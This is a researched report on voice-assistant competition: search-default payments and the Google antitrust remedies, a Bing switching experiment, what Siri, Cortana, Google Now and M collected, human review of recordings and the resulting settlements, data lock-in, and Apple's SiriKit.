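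Danny Sullivan argued against the change in Search Engine Land's *Microsoft blocks Google Chrome & other browsers from Cortana*. Microsoft had complained about software that "circumvented" the design of Windows 10, but Sullivan had chosen Chrome deliberately. Windows had a menu for choosing default apps but no setting for a system-wide default search engine. To make Google the search engine in Edge, he had to visit Google's site and then return to the browser's advanced settings, and Cortana still ignored the choice.

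His complaint is effectively that Microsoft was tying, or making people take one product to get another. Anyone who wanted Cortana's search box now had to accept Bing and Edge with it. People could still remove the box from the taskbar or search in Chrome. Microsoft had restricted only the most prominent place to start a search, but probably the one it cared about most. VentureBeat noted that the company regularly credited Windows 10 with increasing Bing's advertising revenue.

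Microsoft replied that its rivals did the same. Users could not change the search engine in Google Now, Amazon's Alexa or Spotlight, Apple's device search tool. Sullivan thought this was a fair point and added Siri to the list. The comparison is accurate for search engines but does not cover the browser. Windows let people choose a default browser, and Microsoft ignored that choice in Cortana's search box. Apple was stricter and did not let iPhone owners change their default browser until 2020.

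### Who could take over the button?

An assistant involves at least two defaults. One determines which assistant opens when a person presses a button or says a phrase, and the other determines which search engine supplies the web results. In 2016 the choices were these:

| Assistant | Main entry point | Could the user assign it to a rival? | Web search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | The iPhone's Home button | No | Bing |
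| Google Now, then Google Assistant | Android's Home button and the phrase "OK Google" | The button yes, from Android 6.0; the phrase no | Google |
| Cortana | The Windows 10 search box | No, but the user could hide it | Bing |

This arrangement put Microsoft at a disadvantage on the iPhone, where Cortana was just another app. Android was more open because users could set a long press on the Home button to open another company's app, but they had to know the setting existed.

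Siri's web search shows how little say users had in the second default. Apple launched Siri with Google as its source of web results, moved to Bing in 2013 and went back to Google in 2017. It said the last change was meant to make Siri's results consistent with those in Safari, the iPhone's browser, where Google was already the default. Apple had no search engine of its own, so it could switch suppliers as it liked, whereas Google and Microsoft would have had to send their users to a competitor.

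Facebook could not give M its own button or wake phrase on phones that Apple and Google controlled. M's one advantage was that people already opened Messenger often to talk to friends. M Suggestions made better use of this than M had, because it appeared in conversations already under way, so people did not have to open it separately.

### Why people keep a default

A default is valuable because most people leave it alone. In the antitrust case *United States v. Google*, the trial judge found that users rarely change their default search engine and that many do not know they have one, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). People can stay for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

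| Why a person keeps the default | What might change the outcome |
|---|---|
| Changing it takes too much effort | A simpler setting |
| The person never thinks about it | A screen that requires a choice |
| The person wrongly believes the rival is worse | A period of using the rival |
| The person is used to how the product works | Time to get used to the rival |
| The person has tried both and prefers the default | A better rival |

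(A person's stored data can add to the effort of leaving.)

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to separate these reasons for Google and Bing. In March and April 2024 they recruited Americans who used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 people stayed to the end. Before the experiment, 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches. The researchers assigned the Google users to groups at random, and the main ones were these:

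| Group | What the researchers did | What the Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Control (52 people) | Explained how to change bookmarks | Kept searching as before |
| Active Choice (149) | Asked people to choose a default, then helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch Bonus (895) | Paid $10 for using Bing for 14 days, then asked people to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those then chose to keep Bing |
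| Default Change (136) | Paid $10 for using Bing for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing after two months |

Everyone in the Active Choice group had to choose a search engine and got help with the settings, so neither effort nor inattention could explain staying with Google. Hardly any Google users switched to Bing, while 14% of Bing users switched to Google, but the group had only 32 Bing users, so that is four or five people.

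Trying Bing made much more difference. About 19% of the Switch Bonus group (58% of 33%) ended up choosing Bing, against 1.2% of the people who made the same choice without trying it first. Using Bing raised people's rating of its quality by 0.6 standard deviations, and 66% of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they expected. But 57% said they had got used to it, so part of the effect may be habit.

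Nobody reminded people in the Default Change group to switch back, and roughly 37% of the whole group (81% of 46%) were still on Bing two months after a two-day payment. When the researchers asked some of them why, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or had not bothered. A company that wins a default therefore gains both people who come to like the product and people who never get round to leaving.

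#### The model behind the experiment

Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate a model of how people choose. In slightly simplified notation, the share of people who end up using the search engine that did not come with their browser is

s = (1 − φ) × S(Δq − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention to the choice, and Δq is how much better or worse people believe the alternative is. σ is the one-time switching cost, which the factor (1 − δ) spreads over all the future weeks in which a person would use the new search engine. S converts the result into the share of attentive people whose tastes would lead them to switch.

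The researchers estimated that σ was negligible and that φ, the share of people who never consider the alternative, was 34%. Even a rival that every attentive person preferred could therefore win at most 66% of the people who start with the other default. The median Chrome user would have needed $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after some experience with it. That 21-cent drop changed many people's choices because so many were close to indifferent. A $1 payment raised Bing's share to 31%, but $25 raised it only to 74%, so some people strongly preferred Google.

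The model also let the researchers simulate several remedies, including a choice screen in Chrome like the one the European Union requires.

| Simulated change | Bing's share of desktop search | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs | From 11% to 24% | Gain of $6 per person per year |
| Show a choice screen in Chrome | Up 1.3 percentage points | Modest gain |
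| Make Bing the default in every browser | Up 39 points | Loss of $73 per person per year |
| Make Bing the default at first, then show a choice screen | Up 15 points | Almost no change |

Making Bing the default everywhere would do the most for competition in the short run, but it would leave many people on a search engine they like less. The delayed choice screen does better because people choose after trying both search engines. Allcott and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found small effects from ordinary choice screens. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) studied the screens that European regulators required, and Vásquez Duque (2022) ran an online survey experiment.

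The experiment's participants took online surveys for money and were younger and better educated than American adults in general. One of the researchers had worked as a litigation consultant for Google, three had worked at Microsoft Research, and Bing supplied some of the data. Random assignment makes the main results hard to dismiss on those grounds, but the simulations depend more on the model's assumptions.

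#### From search engines to assistants

The finding that switching costs hardly matter does not carry over to the assistants of 2016. Allcott and colleagues studied browsers, where a user who knows the right menu can change the search engine. They warn that the costs could be higher on phones and in search bars built into Windows, Android and iOS, and Cortana's box was one of these. When the owner of a device offers no setting at all, the switching cost σ is in effect infinite, and nobody reaches a rival through that entry point, however good the rival is. Users could search Google from Cortana's box by installing an extension until 28 April 2016, when Microsoft made this impossible.

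The finding about experience carries over better, but for Siri the effect seems to have gone in the opposite direction. Bing gained users because people found it better than they had expected. Siri was the default on every iPhone, and almost everyone tried it. The survey and interviews described earlier suggest that most of them did not become regular users and that Siri's failures put some of them off. After trying it, many people chose to use something else.

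### What Google paid for search defaults

The Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, filed in October 2020, shows how much a default can be worth. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results. He based the ruling on contracts that made Google the exclusive default search engine on browsers and phones.

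Google's arrangement with Apple began as a licence that let Apple offer other search engines too. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue in return for exclusivity. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked for the option of making other search engines the default while keeping its share, and Google refused. Google licensed its Play app store to the makers of Android phones without a fee, but required them to put its search box on the home screen and install Chrome.

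By 2021 Google was paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all its other search costs combined. These figures come from a brief by the US Department of Justice, a party to the case, but they repeat the judge's findings.

Evidence from the trial also put the payment to Apple alone at about $20 billion for 2022. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google, said that Apple received 36% of the revenue from searches in Safari. If that percentage applied to the whole payment, searches in Safari earned Google about

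$20 billion ÷ 0.36 ≈ $56 billion

The two figures are plausible together. A $20 billion payment to Apple fits within a total that had reached $26.3 billion a year earlier, and $56 billion is about a third of the $162 billion Google earned from search and related services in 2022. But the result is approximate, because the $20 billion is an estimate and the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

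After paying Apple its 36% share, Google keeps 64% of the revenue from Safari searches, whereas without the deal it would keep all the revenue from people who still used its search engine. Paying is therefore worthwhile if losing the default would cost Google more than 36% of its Safari revenue. In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, making Bing the default in every browser cut Google's share from 89% to 50%, a loss of about 44%. The simulation covered computers in the United States, so it can't settle the question for iPhones, but it suggests the payment was in a reasonable range.

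This is the price of being a browser's default search engine. Being the default assistant was probably worth much less in 2016, because the most common requests to assistants showed little commercial intent and spoken answers left little room for ads. The closest thing to a market price for an assistant would be a payment for supplying Siri's web results, but neither of the figures for Apple counts those searches separately.

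Apple also had no reason to auction the Siri button. It could sell the search default in Safari because it had no search engine, but Siri was its own product and helped sell iPhones.

### What the court decided about Google Assistant and Gemini

Between the 2024 ruling and the decision on remedies, chatbots became a serious alternative to search engines. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explained that the remedies therefore had to stop Google from carrying its dominance in search into generative AI. Google had argued that AI products fell outside the markets in the case, and Mehta rejected the argument. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, accordingly covers Google Assistant and Gemini, the AI assistant that Google has been putting in its place. It limits Google's contracts in the United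 States in five main ways:

- Google may not make a licence for its Play store depend on a phone maker's installing Google Assistant or Gemini.
- Google may not pay phone makers or carriers to keep rival AI products off their devices.
- Google may pay for the placement of Google Assistant or Gemini, but may not make the payment depend on the placement of its search app or Chrome.
- Google may not make payments to Apple for one default, such as the one in Safari, depend on Apple's also choosing Google in Siri or Spotlight.
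- Contracts for placing any of these products must end within a year.

The AI provisions cover products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. Mehta adopted this wording because the Justice Department's broader version would have covered AI features in products such as Gmail and Google Photos. He set the judgment to take effect after 60 days, on 3 February 2026, and to last for six years.

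He also rejected three stronger remedies: the forced sale of Chrome, compulsory choice screens and a ban on payments for defaults. Google can still pay to be the default if the deal is not exclusive and lasts no more than a year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) points out. Allcott's experiment suggests that rejecting choice screens did little harm to rivals, since people who had never used Bing rarely chose it. Rejecting the payment ban probably mattered more. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) presented the yearly renegotiation as an opening for AI companies, but those companies would have to bid against Google's search profits each time. Mehta acknowledged that distributors would have a reason to stay with Google because it could pay more. He allowed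 the payments to continue because he expected a ban to harm the companies that receive them and Google's other partners.

The judgment restricts what Google can buy from other companies. It does not require Apple to let another assistant use Siri's button, and none of its contract terms stops Google from building Gemini into the Pixel phones it makes itself. (European regulators have taken up access to assistants under separate rules.)

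Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the ruling during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). It argues that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" its search engine because Google gave their users the best experience and paid them the most, as MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reported. The experiment partly supports this argument, because most people who had to choose chose Google. It also supports the government's reply that having the best product does not entitle a monopolist to shut rivals out, because many people who tried Bing liked it more than they had expected.

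The Justice Department and the states cross-appealed on 3 February (Berg, *DOJ, AGs Lodge Cross-Appeal Over Google Search Remedies*, 2026). They want the appeals court to find that Mehta should have decided whether competition could recover without a payment ban before he considered how a ban would harm Google's partners. The states argue that without a ban, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department adds that the matter is urgent because generative AI has given rivals an opening that may close.

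The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The department's brief of 21 October still listed the argument as unscheduled. In the trial court, Google and the government are disputing how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's objection that the government's proposed measures go beyond Mehta's order.

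## What data did the assistants collect, and did it lock users in?

The default determines which assistant a person encounters first, but the companies counted on personal data to make people stay. An assistant with information about someone's commute, family and favourite team can be more useful than a newcomer, which would have to collect it all again. Nield reported that the companies also argued that users' data helped improve the whole service.

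### What each assistant read

The privacy documents of 2015 and 2016, with Google's guidebooks for its own phones and tablets, show four different arrangements.

| Assistant | What it read | Where the data went | What the user could see or delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Now | Searches, location history, calendar, confirmation messages in Gmail | The user's Google Account | Search and location history, which the user could pause or delete |
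| Cortana | Location, contacts, calendar, messages, searches, browsing, voice | The device, the Notebook and a page on Bing.com | Notebook entries, and online data one category at a time |
| Siri | Voice, contact names and relationships, song titles, names of reminder lists, rough location | Apple's servers, under a random identifier | Nothing to view, but turning Siri off deleted the identifier and the data attached to it |
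| M | Its own conversations with the user | Facebook's servers | The chat in Messenger |

Google Now relied on the broadest range of user data. According to Google's *Nexus 7 Guidebook*, opting in to Google Now also turned on location history. The software found flights in Gmail, and Google's *About Gmail Cards* also lists parcels in transit and OpenTable reservations.

People could withdraw any of this data, but they lost some features when they did. They could turn off the Gmail cards with one setting, or pause their search history and lose cards such as sports scores. Switching off location history stopped further collection but kept the existing record. Deleting that record was permanent, and Google's *Nexus 7 (2013) Guide* warned that it could cause problems for Google Now.

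Google also used the same data for other purposes. Its *Privacy Policy* (2016) stated that automated systems analysed content, including emails, to tailor search results and advertising, and that Google might combine personal information from different services. The guidebook's promise not to share people's locations with marketers without permission did not restrict Google's own use of the data. In 2017 Google announced that it would stop using the content of consumer Gmail accounts to personalise ads. Tsai (2018) pointed out that a year later the privacy policy still allowed this, and that Google still analysed mail for other purposes.

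Users could see the data the assistants collected more easily than what the assistants inferred from it. From January 2015 they could look up how many Google Now cards they had received each day and remove the record. But according to The Next Web's *You can now remove Google Now Card data from your Google History* (2015), the record showed only broad categories such as weather, stocks and places, so the man whom Google Now mistook for a Chelsea supporter could not have found the mistake there.

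Microsoft made users' control over their data a selling point for Cortana. Gleeson, the IHS analyst, told Nield that Cortana differed from Google Now mainly in how easily people could choose what data Cortana accessed, through a settings page called the Notebook. Cortana was also optional, and ITPro Today's *Windows 10 Privacy FAQ* (2015) reported that it sent Microsoft nothing until the user activated it.

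The Notebook held only part of the data Cortana stored. Posey (2015), in *What Does Cortana Really Know About You?*, quoted Microsoft's list of what Cortana collected, which ended with "other information on your device", and reasonably asked what that meant. Users had to clear their online interests, saved places (kept in Bing Maps), search history and speech data separately. Microsoft brought many of these controls together on a web dashboard in January 2017 (Microsoft, 2017).

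Microsoft's *Privacy and Windows 10* (2015) promised that Microsoft software did not scan people's email, other communications or files to target advertising, "unlike some other platforms". This was a real difference from Google, but the promise did not cover searches, location or interests. Microsoft's October privacy statement (2017) listed all three among the data that could determine which ads a person saw.

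### Siri's random identifiers

Apple tried to separate the data from the person. Apple's *iOS Security Guide* (2015) describes the process:

1. When someone turned Siri on, the device created random identifiers to use with Apple's servers in place of the owner's account.
2. The device sent some background information, including song titles and the names and relationships in the owner's contacts.
3. At the start of each session it sent the owner's name and a rough location. The server asked for a precise location only if the request needed one.
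4. Apple's server turned the speech into text, worked out the request and returned a command for the device to carry out.
5. Apple discarded the session information after ten minutes of inactivity.

Siri processed some data on the phone without sending it to Apple. If a person asked Siri to read out a new message, the server only sent the phone a command to speak it, so Apple did not receive the message. The phone also listened for "Hey Siri" locally and sent audio only after the sound matched the phrase closely enough.

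Apple kept the recordings much longer than the session information. It stored them with the identifier for six months, then kept a copy without it for up to two years. Before Apple disclosed these periods in 2013, a civil liberties lawyer complained that its terms did not define how it "disassociated" recordings from their owners or how long it kept them, according to MacRumors' *Anonymized Siri Voice Clips Stored by Apple for Up to Two Years* (2013).

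AppleInsider's *Apple reveals it keeps anonymized Siri data for up to 2 years* reported that turning Siri off deleted the identifier and everything attached to it. But once Apple had removed the identifier from a recording, the speaker could no longer have it found and deleted. Even without the identifier, the recorded words may include a name, an address or an illness.

M relied on the least stored data but gave people the least privacy within a conversation, because trainers read the messages. It did not use Facebook's social data, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook's new personal assistant*, although David Marcus said this might change with users' consent. M therefore lacked the information that most distinguished Facebook from its rivals.

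### Differential privacy

Apple also wanted to learn from what people did without collecting it in readable form. Some of this required no collection. For example, an iPhone suggested apps using about 200 megabytes of personal data and models stored on the device. But Apple could not tell from a single phone's data that a new word had become popular.

Apple introduced differential privacy with iOS 10 in September 2016. It adds random noise to each person's data before the data leaves the device, so a company can collect statistics about a group while learning little about any one person. Apple used it for words, emoji and links, but not for Siri recordings.

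A simple version uses coin tosses. Suppose Apple wants to know how many of 10,000 people type a new slang word, and the true number is 3,000. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports the true answer. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, regardless of the true answer.

- About 5,000 phones report truthfully, and 1,500 of them report "yes".
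- The other 5,000 answer at random, and 2,500 of them report "yes".

Apple receives about 4,000 yeses. It knows that about 2,500 are noise and that the rest come from half the phones, so it estimates

(4,000 − 2,500) × 2 = 3,000

One person's "yes" reveals little. Someone who uses the word reports "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who doesn't reports it 25% of the time. The formal definition puts a limit on that ratio. For any report r, and any two possible facts about a person, A and B,

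P(r | A) ≤ e^ε × P(r | B)

Epsilon (ε) measures the possible loss of privacy. Here the ratio is 75 to 25, or 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

Privacy losses add up when a phone reports repeatedly. Ten independent answers to the same question would raise the limit on the ratio from 3 to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) found that Apple's Mac software kept ε to 1 or 2 for each item but allowed a total of up to 16 a day. In the worst case that is a ratio of almost nine million, which is a very weak guarantee.

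The method also needs data from many phones. The estimate in the example would typically be wrong by about one percentage point with 10,000 phones and by about ten with 100. An assistant cannot use it to learn when its owner's flight leaves, because the noise is there to hide such facts. Apple could use the method to improve a product for everyone, but personal help had to rely on data on the device or on the identified requests that Siri still sent.

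### People were listening

Neither random identifiers nor noise protected recordings from the people whom companies paid to check them. Apple's guide described saving recordings to improve Siri. Mayo, in *Siri Recordings Are Heard And Reviewed By Apple Contractors*, noted that it never explicitly mentioned human reviewers. Journalists uncovered the practice at one company after another in 2019:

- **April:** Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to Alexa recordings.
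- **July:** The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. It found 153 that the assistant should not have made, because nobody had given the command.
- **July:** The Guardian reported that contractors who checked Siri's work regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.
- **August:** Vice's technology site Motherboard reported that contractors listened to some Cortana commands and to translated Skype calls.
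- **August:** Bloomberg reported that Facebook had paid contractors to transcribe audio from Messenger.

Apple said it reviewed less than 1% of daily Siri activations, and Google said it reviewed 0.2% of audio snippets. Those shares are small, but the accidental recordings still mattered because people hadn't agreed to share conversations they didn't know a phone was recording. These recordings happen when a device mistakes other speech for its activation phrase and sends it to the server. Requiring a closer match reduces these errors but makes the device miss more genuine requests, and no setting eliminates both problems.

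Apple suspended the reviews in August 2019 and apologised later that month. In the autumn it stopped keeping audio unless users opted in, and allowed only its own employees to listen. Google stopped reviewing people's audio unless they confirmed they agreed. Amazon let users opt out, and Microsoft rewrote its privacy pages to say that people might listen.

More of Siri's work has since moved to the device. Privacy Guides dates the change to 2021, and Apple (2025) states that capable devices process the audio of requests entirely on the device unless the user chooses to share it. But Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* allows the company to keep transcripts for up to two years and use them to train its models, under an identifier that now changes several times an hour. For users who opt in to sharing audio, Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* sets the same two-year limit, except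 for the small portion that staff have reviewed, which Apple may keep longer.

### The settlements

Users sued both Apple and Google over accidental recordings, and both companies settled.

| Case | Amount | Final approval | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | $95 million | Autumn 2025 | About $8.02 per device, $40.10 at most |
| Google Assistant | $68 million | October 2026 | $2 to $56 per claimant |

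Sources give different dates for the final approval of the Siri settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reported it on 4 September, the day of the judge's order. Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, a notice from a law firm that represented the users, gives 16 October, and Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* gives 14 October. The judge probably approved the deal in September and entered the final judgment in October, since someone appealed on 12 November, which would have been too late if the usual 30-day limit had started in early September.

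The appellant withdrew within two weeks, and payments began on 23 January 2026. Claimants had expected up to $20 per device but received $8.02. iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* put the total paid out at about two-thirds of the fund, which implies claims for nearly eight million devices. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019. The settlement equaled about nine hours of Apple's profit in its 2024 financial year, which totaled $93.7 billion.

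Apple settled without admitting wrongdoing. The best-known accusation, that Siri recordings reached advertisers who then targeted the people recorded, remained an allegation (Michigan Public, 2025).

In the Google case, lawyers received $22.7 million and 1.49 million claimants shared the rest (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). That leaves an average of about $30 each, before administrative costs.

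Another Apple settlement is easy to confuse with these because it pays iPhone owners up to $95 each. It concerns Apple's delay in delivering new Siri features, and people can claim until 21 December 2026 (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95 from Apple's AI*). Amazon still faces a case in Illinois over the voiceprints that Alexa uses to recognise speakers. The case had not settled by early October 2026 (Levine, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*).

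### Does more data make an assistant harder to challenge?

The companies' justification for keeping recordings was that data made the assistants better. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023) modelled when such improvement protects a company from competition, in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*. They distinguish across-user learning, in which data from some customers improves the product for others, from within-user learning, in which a person's own use improves it for that person. In simplified form, the value of an assistant to one user is

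value = s + f(N) + g(n)

Here s is the product's quality before it learns anything, N is past use by everybody, and n is past use by this person. The functions f and g rise with use and eventually level off.

Apple kept Siri recordings with an identifier for six months so that Siri could adapt to the individual's voice. It then kept copies without the identifier, which could only help improve Siri in general.

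If across-user learning, f(N), is large, a newcomer offers a worse product to everyone, including people who have never used an assistant. This kind of learning can also create a network effect, in which people choose a product partly because they expect many others to use it and improve it. If within-user learning, g(n), is large, a newcomer can compete equally for new users but will struggle to win over existing ones.

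Either advantage depends on how soon more data stops improving the product much. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright gave the example of smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn what temperatures a household likes. Nest sold the first one that learned, but soon had strong competitors.

For speech recognition, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese technology company Baidu, measured how error rates change with the amount of training data in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Errors fell steadily but ever more slowly, in proportion to the amount of data raised to a power of roughly −0.3. At that rate, it takes ten times as much data to halve the errors:

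| Relative amount of data | Words wrong, if the starting rate is 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

A company with ten times its rival's data always makes half as many errors. Early on, that means an error rate of 10% against 20%, a difference any user would notice, but later the gap shrinks to 2.5% against 5%. The rival can also improve its methods, as Apple did when it moved Siri to neural networks, so it doesn't need as many recordings as the leader.

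Evidence from search is similar. The 2025 version of Allcott and colleagues' study estimated that giving Bing access to Google's query and click data would raise the share of Bing's results that people clicked from 23.5% to 24.8%. Any bias from the study's links to Microsoft would probably have made the estimate larger, since Microsoft would gain from access to the data.

Data is still valuable for rare requests, such as the parrot delivery that M arranged. But some failures, such as Cortana's inability to delete an alarm, had nothing to do with data. Siri and Cortana also had a head start in collecting recordings, and Amazon entered the market in 2014 without a successful phone, yet users in the 2019 comparison rated Alexa significantly above both.

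Learning from each user's own data was the more promising defence against rivals, especially for Google. Cortana could infer where someone worked from a few weeks of weekday locations, and another year of commuting data would add almost nothing. Google Now's search groups often spanned more than a month, so a rival would have needed much longer to learn as much about a person's interests.

### Were users locked in?

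Even a large advantage from personal data locks a person in only if it is hard to give up. Someone will move to another assistant if

value of the rival − value of the current assistant > switching cost

Someone who switched assistants could lose money, time or stored history. The assistants were free, so for a switch on the same device the main loss was time.

Reminders did little to lock users in. The most common ones on Cortana were set for a particular time, so they expired on their own. A user could leave the old ones in place and enter new ones elsewhere.

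Habits took longer to replace, since people had learned by trial and error which phrases worked. But most regular users had shortened their requests to commands like "weather", which any of the assistants understood.

Users who switched assistants had to link their accounts again. Microsoft's *Cortana and privacy* describes services that a user could link to Cortana, such as Spotify. Users also had to re-enter facts about family members, such as the parents and addresses that Graham had to set up for Siri.

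**History** was the hardest data to replace, because a rival assistant could not read the searches and journeys stored in a Google Account. It was also the easiest to keep, since someone could use Siri for calls and reminders and still search with Google, without losing anything from the account.

Suppose moving to a new assistant takes half an hour and saves ten seconds a day. The user recovers that time in 180 days. If the new assistant saves two seconds a day, recovering it takes about two and a half years, and most people wouldn't bother. So a small amount of work to switch can hold people who hardly use an assistant, but the company also gains least from them.

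The evidence on behaviour fits weak lock-in at most. Two of Luger and Sellen's 14 regular users had both Siri and Google Now, an example of multi-homing (using competing services side by side). The number is small, but it shows that people could use one assistant without giving up another. The survey of iPhone users cited by Cowan and colleagues suggests that many more people stopped using their assistant.

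This is abandonment rather than switching, and the inequality above doesn't account for it. Every user also had the touchscreen, which they already knew and could use without any training. Whatever Siri had learned about them was worth less than the trouble of using Siri. Data could have locked users in only if the assistants had first become useful enough to keep.

The device created a more serious kind of lock-in. Siri users who moved to Android lost Siri along with the money they had spent on the phone and its apps. Francisco Jeronimo of the research firm IDC told Nield that carrying the same data between a laptop, a tablet and a car would be extremely valuable to users. This would also make the company that provided it harder to leave. Microsoft tried this by putting Cortana on other companies' phones, but few people used it there.

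### What data portability changed

Data portability lets people take their data from one service to another, which should make switching easier. Under its 2016 privacy policy, Google already let users export information from many of its services. Microsoft's October 2017 statement explained how to view, edit and delete data for many of its products. The following year, Microsoft (2018) added tools for moving data elsewhere and extended the rights in Europe's new data protection law to users everywhere.

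That law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018, four months after M closed. Article 20 gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided in a common, machine-readable format and pass it to another company. This right applies when a company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators interpreted "provided" to include data that a service observes, such as searches and locations, but not what it infers from them. A Google Now user could therefore export years of searches, but not the interest categories that Google had built from them.

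Siri's identifiers complicate the right further, because they kept recordings separate from people's accounts, which also made the recordings harder to take to a rival. Article 11 releases a company from most such requests if it can show that it cannot identify the person, unless the person supplies the information needed for identification.

A right to a file is of little use unless another assistant can read it, and the law did not require anyone to build such an assistant. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has bound the largest platforms since March 2024, goes further by requiring continuous, real-time access to the data. Its rules cover Google Search, the source of much of Google Now's data about people.

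## Who decided which other businesses an assistant could reach?

Even with all of a user's Google data, a rival assistant could not book a table unless a restaurant or booking company took the reservation. Each assistant's owner decided which outside companies could connect to it and what they could do. Since 2012, Siri had worked with a few partners that Apple chose, such as OpenTable. In 2016, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Google all invited outside developers in, but on very different terms.

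### What Apple opened

Apple announced on 13 June 2016 that outside apps could work with Siri. Its senior vice president Craig Federighi told developers that people would be able to say "send a WeChat", as *Apple opens up Siri, other systems to woo developers* (2016) reported. The tools, called SiriKit, arrived with iOS 10 that autumn. Apple had drawn up a list of domains, and an app could use SiriKit only if it did something on the list:

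- make audio or video calls
- send messages
- send or request payments
- search photos
- start and stop workouts
- book rides
- adjust a car's settings, such as heating and radio, through CarPlay, Apple's system for using an iPhone in a car

MacStories found an eighth domain, restaurant reservations, which let apps check for available tables and book one. Companies had to apply to Apple before they could use this domain.

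The first apps came mostly from well-known companies. Apple's *Hey Siri, send John $10* (2016) named Square Cash and the British bank Monzo for payments, and WhatsApp and LinkedIn for messages. Apple's *Hey Siri, book me a ride* (2016) added Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company Didi, whose cars people could order through Siri in more than 400 cities. MacStories admired SiriKit's design but thought its domains favoured the kinds of app that large companies make, and suggested treating it as a public beta.

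### How a request passed from Siri to an app

Apple's 2016 developer talk *Introducing SiriKit* used this request to an invented payment app as an example: "Send Buttercup 85 bucks on Unicorn Pay for rainbow polish."

1. Siri turned the speech into text and identified the domain (payments) and the intent (send a payment).
2. It filled in the details, which were the app, the payee, the amount and the reason. It took "bucks" to mean US dollars, using clues such as the user's location.
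3. In a step called "resolve", Siri checked each detail with the app. If Unicorn Pay knew three people called Buttercup, it returned the three names and Siri asked the user to choose.
4. In the "confirm" step, the app checked that the user had signed in and had enough money. Siri then asked the user to approve the payment.
5. In the "handle" step, the app sent the money and reported the result, ideally within two or three seconds. Siri told the user.

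Robby Walker of Apple said, "Siri handles the conversation and your application just handles the functionality." One user might give every detail in a single sentence, while another might use 27 words and forget to name the recipient, and Siri dealt with both. A small company could therefore offer spoken commands in many languages without building any language software.

In return, Apple controlled almost everything the customer heard. The app could influence the conversation only by choosing from a fixed set of replies, such as that a detail was missing or a value was unsupported. It received a structured record of the request instead of the customer's own words, so a payment company could learn little from SiriKit about how its customers talked. An app could add its own graphics to Siri's answer, but users could not tap them.

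Apple also required users to say the app's name so that they would know when their data was going to another company. This limited Apple's power to steer customers, because someone who asks for a Lyft has already chosen the company. If a user with both Lyft and Uber installed asked only for a ride, Siri asked which one to use. But Siri sent texts through Apple's own Messages app unless the user named another, which gave Apple's app a small advantage.

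### Why music and maps were missing

Developers noticed the gaps at once. *SiriKit* (2016), a round-up on the software developer Michael Tsai's blog, quotes the journalist Andrew Cunningham, who listed music, video, maps and to-do apps among the omissions. He suggested that some might compete too directly with Apple products such as Apple Music and Apple Maps. Another contributor, Clark Goble, wanted to start a podcast in the car and thought the domains Apple had chosen were the least useful to him.

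If Cunningham was right, Apple was self-preferencing, or favouring its own services over those of rivals that depend on its platform. Federighi, however, said Apple had started with subjects Siri already understood well and would add others as it improved.

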